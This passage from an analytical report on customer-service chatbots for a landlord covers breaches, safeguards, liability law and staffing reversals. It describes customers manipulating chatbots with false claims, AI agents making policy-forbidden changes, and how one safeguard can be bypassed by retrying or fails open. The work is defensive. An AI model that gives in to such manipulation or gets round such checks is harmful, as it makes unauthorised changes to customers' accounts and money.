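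Customers can manipulate a chatbot because its language model receives the organisation's instructions and the customer's message as one long text. Training teaches the model to prioritise the organisation's instructions, but does not guarantee that it always will. A customer can add their own instructions or lie about the facts, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved an exception.

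Customers' lies matter more when the chatbot can change records. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran 20 airline tasks four times each with simulated customers who made persuasive false claims to get changes that policy forbade. An AI agent built on GPT-5.4, with no extra safeguards, made the forbidden changes 20% of the time.

Better documents do little to protect a chatbot from someone who is lying. Newer models are generally harder to manipulate, but limiting what the chatbot can do is more dependable, because no customer can talk it into issuing a refund if it has no means of issuing one. It can still promise a refund, as the Chevrolet chatbot promised a car, and only a check on its replies would catch that. Using an open-weight model slightly increases the risk, because an attacker who finds out which model the organisation uses can download a copy and practise on it in private.

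### AI agents that act on accounts

The most serious case of 2026 involved a support tool that Meta had built to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers gave the tool their own email addresses, and it sent them password reset links for other people's accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May.

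Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the AI tool "worked properly" and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which should have checked that the email address belonged to the account. If this explanation is right, a better model would not have helped. Meta switched the tool off on the day it found the problem, cancelled the outstanding links, and promised to repair the check before relaunching.

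A second proof of identity would have stopped most of the damage. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the attackers said their method failed on accounts that required one, and that even a code sent by text message would probably have been enough.

A support worker might have hesitated before sending a reset link to an unfamiliar address, although criminals fool workers too. A faulty AI agent can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anybody checks, far more often than one worker could in a day. A daily count of reset links sent to new addresses might have exposed the problem much sooner.

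An in-house chatbot would be just as vulnerable, and the organisation would have to write and test the identity check itself. If the example organisation let a chatbot change tenants' contact or bank details, it should send the confirmation link only to an address or phone number already on file. Tenants who have lost access to both would need to speak to a worker.

### Customer data in connected systems

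In August 2025, thieves stole customer data through Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, without tricking it into writing anything. Drift talks to visitors on business websites and passes likely buyers to sales staff through Salesforce, software in which many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft therefore held digital access keys to its clients' Salesforce accounts.

Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those keys, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. From 8 to 18 August they used the keys to download clients' records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thieves also took keys to other services that clients had connected to Drift, including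 Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI.

Attackers stole the text of support tickets from Cloudflare, an internet services company. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 keys to its own services, presumably because customers had pasted them into messages asking for help. Cloudflare saw no sign that anyone had misused the keys, and replaced them all. A landlord's tickets might contain bank details or the code to a tenant's front door.

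Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in this incident. A sales chatbot needs to add new contacts but has no obvious need to read old support tickets. A better model, better documents or a worker checking every reply would not have prevented the incident.

Running the language model in-house would not have prevented the theft either, because the thieves took the keys from the chatbot's vendor, not from a model supplier. To avoid that risk, an organisation has to run the whole chatbot itself, including the software that connects it to customer records. One fewer outside company then holds its tenants' data, and the organisation is a less tempting target than a vendor with thousands of clients. But the keys are then on its own server, and its staff have to protect them. Intruders had access to the systems of Salesloft, a software company, over a period of months, and a housing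 association with one IT generalist could easily take as long to notice them.

### Customers who cannot reach a worker

Some chatbots keep replying without solving the customer's problem. Most of the evidence comes from complaints, which give only the customer's side. Melanie Warrick, the co-founder of a healthcare company, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent the same canned and probably AI-written answer several times without fixing an error in a feature. Warrick stopped using it. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer who wanted to return to monthly billing describes "an endless loop" of automated or templated replies, with no meaningful review by a person.

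The dependable remedy for stuck customers is a button that always leads to a support worker, along with a fixed rule that transfers them after two failed answers. A better model would only reduce the number who get stuck. Neither the button nor the rule requires a language model, so it doesn't matter whether the model is in-house, but both require enough workers to take the conversations. At night, the chatbot could at least take a phone number and say when somebody will call.

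Leaving customers stuck can also undermine the savings a chatbot is meant to bring. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in February and March. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% said access to a person was essential when companies use this kind of AI.

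The same survey gives some reason for caution about such statements. In it, 49% of customers said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact. Gartner analyst Eric Keller blames earlier bad experiences for the difference. These probably explain part of it, but some of the companies may not have offered a chatbot at all.

In the earlier example of checking closed conversations, the chatbot failed to solve about 1,400 problems a month. If each problem came from a different tenant, and 73% of those tenants refused to use the chatbot again, about 1,000 would phone next time. A short pilot would miss most of this effect. Keller advises starting with a few types of request that the chatbot resolves reliably, which also seems the best way to avoid losing tenants' trust in the first month.

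### Checks on what the chatbot writes

The simplest safeguard against invented answers is to let the chatbot answer only from retrieved text. The test by Do Rosario and colleagues showed that instructing it to do so isn't enough on its own. A stricter method is to use program code that withholds the answer whenever the search finds nothing relevant. Even then, a passage can be on the right subject but lack the answer, and the documents themselves may be wrong.

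A second model can compare each draft reply with the documents and the policy before the customer sees it. This would have had a fair chance of stopping Cursor's email, since no document mentioned the rule in the email. But the second model can make the same mistakes as the first, and it adds a delay and a charge to every reply. Like the AI judge in Im's study, it may approve forbidden changes if it isn't given the policy.

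### Checks on what the chatbot does

Fixed code is the strongest protection for actions such as refunds. The model can request a refund, but an ordinary program approves it only after checking that the tenant has logged in, the money is owed and nobody has already paid it. A tenant can't persuade the program to approve a refund, because it doesn't process the conversation. However, somebody has to write every condition correctly, and in Meta's case a check of this kind failed.

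A spending cap limits the loss when the other checks fail. Suppose the example organisation lets its chatbot credit tenants $25 for a missed repair appointment, up to a total of $250 a day. If someone finds a way to claim credits dishonestly on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the organisation loses at most $1,000 over the four calendar days. A limit of $25 per credit alone would not be enough, because the chatbot could issue hundreds of them. Once the chatbot reaches the daily cap, however, honest tenants have to wait for a worker. The cap also does not protect passwords or personal data.

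Asking the customer to confirm an action catches misunderstandings. If the chatbot writes, "I'll cancel Tuesday's plumber and book Thursday at 9. Is that right?", a tenant who only wanted to change the time on Tuesday can object. The program should not make the change until the tenant has agreed to those exact details. Confirmation does not protect against an impostor, who will agree to everything.

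### Measured effects of the safeguards

Kang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the airline tasks from tau2-bench. The AI agent had to avoid a forbidden change in 24 of the tasks and complete a permitted one in the other 26. The table shows how often a GPT-5.4 agent succeeded, averaged over four attempts at each task.

| Safeguard | Avoided a forbidden change | Completed a permitted change |
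|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Fixed code (ToolGuard) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| Second model checking each change (PolicyGuard) | 100% | 44.2% |
| Second model guiding the whole procedure (PolicyGuide) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed code prevented most of the forbidden changes, but it also halved the number of permitted changes the agent completed. This suggests that trying to turn a whole policy into code is risky, although a few simple rules, such as a maximum refund, should cause much less trouble. The second model prevented more forbidden changes than the fixed code and let the agent complete more permitted ones, but Kang and colleagues have an interest in this result because PolicyGuard is their earlier work.

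PolicyGuide, a new method, is designed to prevent mistakes earlier in the conversation. Before launch, a language model turns the written policy into a chart of steps, and people check the chart. For rebooking a repair, the steps might be to identify the tenant, find the job, offer times, get the tenant's agreement and then make the booking. Each time the customer writes, a second model identifies which steps are complete and gives the AI agent its next instruction. The customer's messages are enough to establish what they want, but facts about eligibility have to come from company records. Ordinary code, rather than the model, keeps track of the position in the chart.

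The benefit was greatest where the order of the steps mattered most. In phone support, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. It rose from 46% to 62% for the airline, but only from 59.6% to 61.4% for the shop, a difference that could be due to chance. PolicyGuard barely helped in phone support, raising the share to 20.2%, because it steps in only when the agent is about to change a record. By then, the agent may already have given the customer the wrong instructions.

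Giving the agent the chart and leaving it to follow the steps raised the four-attempt success rate from 25% to 32.5% on a smaller set of 40 phone-support tasks, compared with 67.5% for the full method. On 40 shop tasks, it lowered the rate from 57.5% to 35%. An organisation that only pastes its procedures into a chatbot's instructions shouldn't assume that the chatbot will follow them.

PolicyGuide also reduced the success rate of manipulative customers from 20% to 8.7%, and PolicyGuard reduced it to 12.5%. With 80 attempts for each method, the difference between them is about three attempts, too few to show which is better.

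Choosing a better model can help as much as adding a safeguard. Without any extra checks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, more than GPT-5.4 completed with PolicyGuide. Adding either PolicyGuide or PolicyGuard raised Claude's score to 78%.

The method still leaves many errors. In 160 phone-support runs, the agent reached the right outcome and followed every required step 56.2% of the time with PolicyGuide, compared with 17.5% without it. Of the 18 runs that ended with the wrong outcome, 10 failed because the checker transferred the customer to a worker too early, which is one of the safer errors for a landlord.

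PolicyGuide's block on unauthorised changes is also fairly easy to get past. It blocks only one attempt after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately retries can make the change. If the checker fails, the conversation continues without it. Kang and colleagues tested it only with simulated customers and say it should not be the only control on high-stakes actions, so a refund would still need a check in fixed code.

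The checker costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $2,000 a month for the example organisation's 5,000 conversations. That is more than the $1,923 estimated earlier for the whole API arrangement, including staff time. Checking only the conversations that might change a record would be more sensible. If those made up a fifth of the total, the checker would cost $400 a month.

An in-house model could run the extra checks for little more than the price of electricity, because its graphics card is idle most of the time. But the checkers in the study were all large commercial models. A small model that misreads the policy when answering a tenant may well misread it again when checking the answer, so the organisation would need to test the checker separately on replies known to be wrong.

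## Legal responsibility and the right to reach a human

If a chatbot makes a false promise despite the safeguards, the customer may expect the organisation to honour it or pay for the consequences. General law already makes organisations of any size responsible for what they tell customers. Newer laws also require organisations to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to let customers reach a person, but many of these laws apply only to large companies.

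### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

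Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable".

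Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| Negligence | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not say why customers should check one part of its website against another |
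| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was right |
| Loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Moffatt probably should have received $20 more, because the decision lists the combined price of the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and its total for the reduced outbound fare is $10 too high.

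### What the ruling leaves open

A small-claims decision like this one does not bind courts in British Columbia or anywhere else, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. According to Business Law Today, companies "clearly remain liable" for inaccurate information from AI tools. That is probably right in most cases, but one small-claims decision can't establish it.

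The chatbot in the case may not have used a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT came out. The wrong answer could have been a stock reply that somebody forgot to update. Rivers therefore had no reason to consider how much testing counts as reasonable care when software writes a new answer each time. An organisation that had tested its chatbot on 300 past requests and reviewed conversations every week would have a better defence than Air Canada did, but the ruling does not guarantee that it would win.

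Rivers also did not decide whether small print can protect a company. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not supply a copy, so the defence failed for lack of evidence. A landlord shouldn't count on a disclaimer, because consumer law in many countries limits the liability businesses can exclude, and a warning about the chatbot's answers is hard to reconcile with an invitation to ask it anything.

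The requirement of reasonable reliance gives organisations some protection. The customer who got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer a car for one dollar could hardly claim to have believed the offer. But a tenant who reads in a chatbot's reply that an engineer will come within 24 hours has good reason to believe it. If nobody comes and the tenant pays for two nights in a hotel, the case looks a lot like Moffatt's.

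Most wrong answers cost the customer nothing, and few people sue over small sums. Still, at an error rate of 1%, the example organisation's chatbot would give 50 bad answers a month. If three of them led to payments of $800 each, the total would be $2,400, more than the estimated $1,923 cost of running the whole API arrangement.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but an organisation should also keep its own record of each conversation for as long as a claim is possible, including which version of which document the chatbot used. Without that record, it can't tell a real promise from an invented one.

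### Disclosing that the chatbot is a machine

Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to meet, because one sentence at the start of a chat is usually enough. The rules are meant to prevent cases like the reply that Cursor's customers received from "Sam".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) explains that the state's 2018 disclosure law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. That law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only books repairs. The state's new law on customer service chatbots, AB 1609, applies whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. Covered companies may never present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

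New York City's consumer protection department proposed a stricter rule in October 2026. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it used a chatbot or phone menu without clearly telling customers at the start that they were not dealing with a person.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The duty has no revenue threshold, so it covers a small landlord's chatbot as well as a bank's.

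### California's right to reach a person

AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, is mainly about customers' access to a human. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. The law applies to businesses that have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and serve customers with a California account address, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

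During business hours, these companies must let customers ask for a person through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day. After that, it must try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute limit on connecting does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are largely exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with their own regulator's rules.

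A company makes a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A company that plans its staffing sensibly but misses the limit on an unusually busy day should therefore be safe. The law also excuses emergencies and computer or telephone outages.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, so a customer stuck with a chatbot can't sue under this law. Its text does not settle whether each customer counts as a separate violation. If each one does, a company that failed 100 customers could owe up to $5,000 + 99 × $10,000 = $995,000. If a court treated the whole failure as one violation, the most it could owe is $5,000, a trivial amount for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

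### The union's case and the objections

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer service staff, sponsored the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes the union's letter at length. The union argues that chatbots leave people stuck in loops of scripted replies, and that the consequences can be serious when someone needs help with their health, job or basic needs. It also warns that uncontrolled use of chatbots could displace workers, who provide "essential labor that cannot be fully understood by an automated tool".

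The union has an obvious interest in keeping those jobs, but the complaint about loops doesn't depend on that interest. In the Gartner survey described earlier, 87% of customers considered access to a person essential. The Senate committee's analysis exaggerated in stating that "everybody hates" AI chatbots, since 49% of customers in the Gartner survey would have used one if the company had provided it.

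Several objections concern time limits that the legislature later loosened. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which reproduces the successive versions, shows that the bill originally required access to a person within five minutes. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that this ignored normal changes in demand, one of the main reasons companies use chatbots. The legislature then raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the good-faith standard.

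The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still opposed the bill in June. In a letter, they argued that companies might have to keep enough staff for peak demand at all times (CalChamber, 2026). They also warned that a fixed limit would make workers rush and make it harder to put urgent calls first.

Allowing companies to offer an appointment addresses much of this. A utility company can immediately connect a customer who smells gas and call another back the next day about a bill. The chamber had asked for 48 hours instead of one business day, but one business day still lets a company spread a sudden rush over a much longer period. The final text adopts some of the chamber's other requests, including using the account address to decide who counts as a Californian.

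The chamber asked for penalties that did not multiply by customer or call, and for a chance to correct a first violation before paying, but the law includes neither. The chamber's objection seems fair, because it is uncertain how courts will count violations.

InternetWorks, an industry group quoted by the Senate committee, argued that offering a chatbot to a few users would create expensive duties to all users, so companies would fall back on help pages and forums. The final law gives companies little reason to do that, because it requires large companies to offer a person in their customer service whether or not they have a chatbot, and its definition of "services" excludes those with a free option. The Business Software Alliance objected in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) to covering services that businesses sell to each other. The law exempts channels used only for such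 services.

Reason's other argument still applies. Companies don't have to record or report how long customers wait, so a prosecutor may have only customers' complaints to go on. Reason would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved. That is a better goal, but it would probably be even harder to enforce than the 15-minute standard. A prosecutor can at least time a wait, whereas companies can count customers who gave up as resolved cases.

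### Food delivery and New York

California already had a narrower rule for food delivery platforms, signed in October 2025. Restaurant Dive reports that platforms can use automated support but must let customers connect promptly with a person if the automation can't resolve the problem. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation Refunds and Rights to a Human* identifies the law as AB 578 and describes it as part of a wider trend towards allowing automation with a person as a fallback.

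Under the delivery law, customers have a right to reach a person only if the automation fails, whereas under AB 1609 they only have to ask. The chamber wanted AB 1609 to work more like the delivery law. The right to ask is much more useful to customers, because a chatbot that wrongly classes a problem as solved will not detect the failure, and the company may not either.

New York City's proposal covers access to a person as well as disclosure. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to let customers talk to a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". Their systems would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to useless menus or giving irrelevant or incorrect answers. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a requirement to connect customers quickly with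 a person when a chatbot can't do what they ask.

The city calls the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The part about incorrect answers does look new. It could let the city act against a company whose chatbot misinforms customers, as Air Canada's did, without waiting for a customer to lose money and sue. The city would have had difficulty meeting that standard with its own MyCity chatbot, which told employers they could take workers' tips.

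### Rights to a person in Europe

In Europe, the right to reach a human is spread across several laws. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, and EU countries had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a loan or insurance policy, the consumer can ask for a person before signing, and in justified cases afterwards.

Spain adopted a broader customer service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. The law bars companies from relying on automated answering alone, but it mainly covers large companies and suppliers of essential services such as water and energy.

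Article 22 of the GDPR applies to organisations of any size. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and when such a decision is permitted, the person affected can usually have a human review it. A chatbot makes no such decision when it quotes the parking rules, but it might when it refuses a tenant's request to stay in a home after a partner's death.

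### Which duties reach the example organisation

| Rule | Does it apply to the example organisation? |
|---|---|
| Responsibility for false statements | Yes, almost anywhere, though the details vary |
| AI Act, disclosure | Yes, if it operates in the EU |
| GDPR, human review of serious automated decisions | Yes, if it operates in the EU |
| AB 1609, disclosure and access to a person | No, its revenue is far too low |
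| AB 578, food delivery | No |
| New York City's proposed rule | Possibly, if it operates there and the city adopts the rule |
| Directive 2023/2673, financial services | No, unless it sells something like insurance or loans |
| Spain's customer service law | Probably not, because of its size |

AB 1609's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue excludes nearly every landlord. A landlord charging $1,000 a month per home would need about 42,000 homes to reach it. Social landlords may also have duties under housing law or their regulator's rules, especially on complaints and repairs, and these still apply when a chatbot answers tenants.

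### Whether an in-house model changes the legal position

Who runs the model makes very little difference to the organisation's responsibility for a false answer. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website without knowing what software produced the answer or who had built it. A tenant dealing with the example organisation could make the same argument whether the chatbot used GPT-6 Luna, Fin or an open-weight model in the office.

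An organisation that buys a finished product may be able to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to cover some of the cost of wrong answers. Developers usually release open-weight models "as is", without accepting responsibility for the results, so an organisation running one has nobody to claim against, except perhaps the contractor that set it up.

Under the EU's AI Act, building a chatbot can also make an organisation its provider, which carries the disclosure duty. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. With a finished product, that is normally the vendor. If the example organisation hires a developer to build its own chatbot, the organisation becomes the provider, even if the underlying model runs on OpenAI's computers. For an ordinary support chatbot, this mostly means making sure the disclosure notice appears.

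Fine-tuning is very unlikely to subject an organisation to the much heavier duties of general-purpose model developers. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company takes on those duties for a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Training once on all the example organisation's past conversations would take about 1/50,000 of the computation used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens.

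### A plan with no support workers left

A company covered by AB 1609 can't replace its whole support team with a chatbot, because a person has to take the call within 15 minutes or keep the appointment. That person can be a contractor, so an outside call centre would do. But the law seems to accept anyone who provides customer service, even someone who can only read out the same documents as the chatbot. Such a person could do no more than the chatbot for a tenant who wants a late fee waived.

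The law does not cover the example organisation, but it is a useful test of how far the organisation could cut its staff. If its chatbot did as well as T-Tech's, only 19.2% of conversations, or 960 a month, would reach a worker. At 11.5 minutes each, the average calculated earlier for the harder conversations that remain, these would take 184 hours, more than one person's working month of 160. Covering ten hours a day, five days a week, would also need at least two people, and three would be safer to allow for holidays and illness. T-Tech's chatbot handled a single topic, so a landlord's would probably pass on a larger share of conversations.

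Two workers could still cope with a sudden rush under the Californian rule. If the heating failed in a tower block and 30 tenants asked for a person at once, the workers could start only four conversations within 15 minutes. Talking to the other 26 would take about two and a half hours, so the workers could offer them same-day appointments. With no workers, nobody could call any of the tenants.

Making it easier to reach a person also reduces the savings from a chatbot. CX Foundation (2026) reports Gartner's warning that laws of this kind could raise demand for staffed support by as much as 30% over two years. In the earlier example, where the chatbot took all the easy requests, about 2,600 conversations a month still reached a worker, including customers who came back. A 30% rise would add 780 conversations, which at 8 minutes each would take up 104 of the 170 hours the chatbot saved. Looking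 after the chatbot takes another 30, which leaves 36 hours. Each of the eight workers now spends about 83 hours a month in conversation, so the saving falls from about two posts to less than half of one.

Gartner's figure is a forecast and an upper limit. An organisation that already has a clear button for reaching a worker should see a smaller rise, but a manager who had cut two posts would still need to hire again. Employment law can also make job cuts harder, as Australia's Commonwealth Bank found when its staff union took it to a workplace tribunal.

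## Documented cases of reversal

In August 2025, while a union dispute was still before a tribunal, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologised to 45 support workers whose jobs it had planned to cut, and let them stay. News reports call this a reversal, but they also use the word for Klarna, a Swedish payments company whose chatbot continued to handle most of its customer conversations. The term is therefore useful only if it is clear what each organisation undid.

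### Four kinds of reversal

| Kind | What the organisation does | What happens to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Job cuts cancelled | Keeps workers it had planned to dismiss | Usually stays |
| Workers rehired | Hires people again for jobs it had already cut | Usually stays, with less to do |
| Chatbot withdrawn | Switches the chatbot off, with or without bringing workers back | Goes |
| Human option added | Makes it easier for customers to reach a person | Still handles most conversations |

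An organisation can combine several forms of reversal. Withdrawing a chatbot is the clearest sign that it was unfit for its job. Cancelled job cuts may only mean that managers misjudged the workload. A company can also let customers reach a person while giving the chatbot more to do.

### Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot found out what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when necessary. At the end of July the bank said it no longer needed 45 of the workers who answered calls. In *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the Finance Sector Union counted 90 job cuts in all, including some workers who answered customers' online chats.

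The bank reportedly justified the cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that its members saw calls increasing, while managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union also says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

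The bank cancelled the cuts about three weeks after announcing them. In a statement quoted in Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that a rise in calls would last for months. Lee also cites a newspaper report that the bank had to concede that calls had gone up.

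Both sides seem to accept that calls rose, but neither has shown that the voice bot caused the rise. Some callers may have rung again after the bot misunderstood them, or demand may have grown for unrelated reasons. The bank backed down before the next hearing, due on 25 August, and does not seem to have published its call figures.

The reported saving of 2,000 calls a week was too small to justify cutting 45 workers, even if it was real. It amounts to about 44 calls per worker, which would fill a 38-hour week only if each call lasted 51 minutes. At a more ordinary eight minutes, 2,000 calls take 267 hours, the work of seven people. The bot may also have shortened the remaining calls by finding out the reason for each one first, but the bank's public statements gave no figure for that.

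A fall of 2,000 calls a week would also have been hard to detect. Microsoft, which helped build the bank's newer customer service system, says the bank's contact centre takes 50,000 calls a day. The figures come from different dates, but the fall would probably be less than 1% of calls. An outage in the bank's app could easily change a week's calls by more than that, and the bot had been running for less than two months.

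The bank could have kept the 45 jobs for a few months while it checked whether calls were really falling, and left some vacancies unfilled instead. It told iTnews that it had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail division. The 45 jobs made up about 2% of the bank's contact centre staff, which Information Age puts at 2,400.

Not everyone came back after the bank cancelled the cuts. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and helped test the chatbot's answers before losing the job. Sullivan chose not to return, so the bank lost someone who knew both its customers and its chatbot's mistakes, the experience needed to review a chatbot's conversations every week.

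### What the bank did next

The bank continued to automate customer support after its apology. Brunskill's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI* summarises a July 2026 Bloomberg report that hundreds of overseas workers who supported the bank's online chat had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the conversations. Many were contractors at Nutun, an outsourcing company with a call centre near Johannesburg. One person familiar with the work said the change would save the bank tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank replied that it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centres in six months.

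If Bloomberg's report is right, the bank has now replaced several times as many support workers as it kept in 2025. The difference in treatment may be due more to the workers' contracts than to the chatbot's quality. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* says that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy duties in Australian employment law. The 45 employees had a union that could make the bank defend its figures before a tribunal, while the workers in South Africa had no such protection.

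The chat workers in the original 90 don't seem to have benefited either. The bank's apology covered only the 45 phone jobs. The Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* lists further jobs the bank decided to keep, but they were in lending, broker services and digital accessibility.

The second round of cuts probably had better evidence behind it, because by then the bank had been running its generative AI chatbot since November 2024. Microsoft says that about 84.6% of "self-service messaging interactions" in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. People Matters and a July article in Information Age reported this as almost nine in ten customer conversations handled without a person. That is a much broader claim, because Microsoft's figure excludes phone calls and covers only the chats that count as self-service. Microsoft also doesn't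 explain how the bank checks that a problem has been solved, so the figure could be closer to a containment rate than a resolution rate.

### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built on OpenAI's models rather than its own had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two thirds of the company's customer service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time support workers. Klarna also claimed that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with workers, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that settling a request took less than 2 minutes, down from 11 (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a financial gain of $40 million.

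Klarna at least measured repeat contacts and satisfaction as well as volume, but it did so after only one month. As at Nubank, passing difficult requests to workers probably raised the chatbot's scores.

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its support and that the result was "lower quality". A spokesperson told CX Dive that customers should always be able to speak to a human. The chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries.

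Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, soon denied headlines saying that the company's experiment had failed. In an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he said that Klarna was giving AI more work. He said the chatbot handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people, and that the new workers would take the higher-end conversations Klarna had previously outsourced.

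The admission and the denial are compatible. Siemiatkowski followed his remark about quality with a promise to invest in human support, so he may have been referring partly to the outsourced workers who handled whatever the chatbot couldn't. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, blames the chatbot more directly. She told CX Dive in November 2025 that customers had complained of generic answers and that the chatbot couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna itself reported that satisfaction had not fallen.

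Some of the figures Klarna gave in 2025 were not new. The company said response times had improved by 82% since launch, which matches a fall from 11 minutes to 2 ($1 - 2/11 \approx 82\%$). It also repeated the 25% fall in repeat contacts and the two-thirds share. The figures may have stayed the same for 15 months, but Klarna was more likely quoting the results of the first month.

The headcount estimates are even harder to compare:

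| Date | Claimed volume a month | Claimed equivalent in workers | Volume per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2.3 million conversations | 700 | About 3,300 |
| May 2025 | 1.3 million errands | 800 | About 1,600 |

At the 2024 rate, 1.3 million errands would take only 400 people. Klarna may have switched from counting conversations to counting errands, each of which can take several conversations, or the chatbot may have taken on longer tasks. Either way, the rise from 700 to 800 is poor evidence that the chatbot was doing more. The 2024 rate is also more than five times the 625 conversations a month that each worker at the example organisation handles. A landlord planning its staffing with Klarna's ratio would conclude that two people could do the work of eight.

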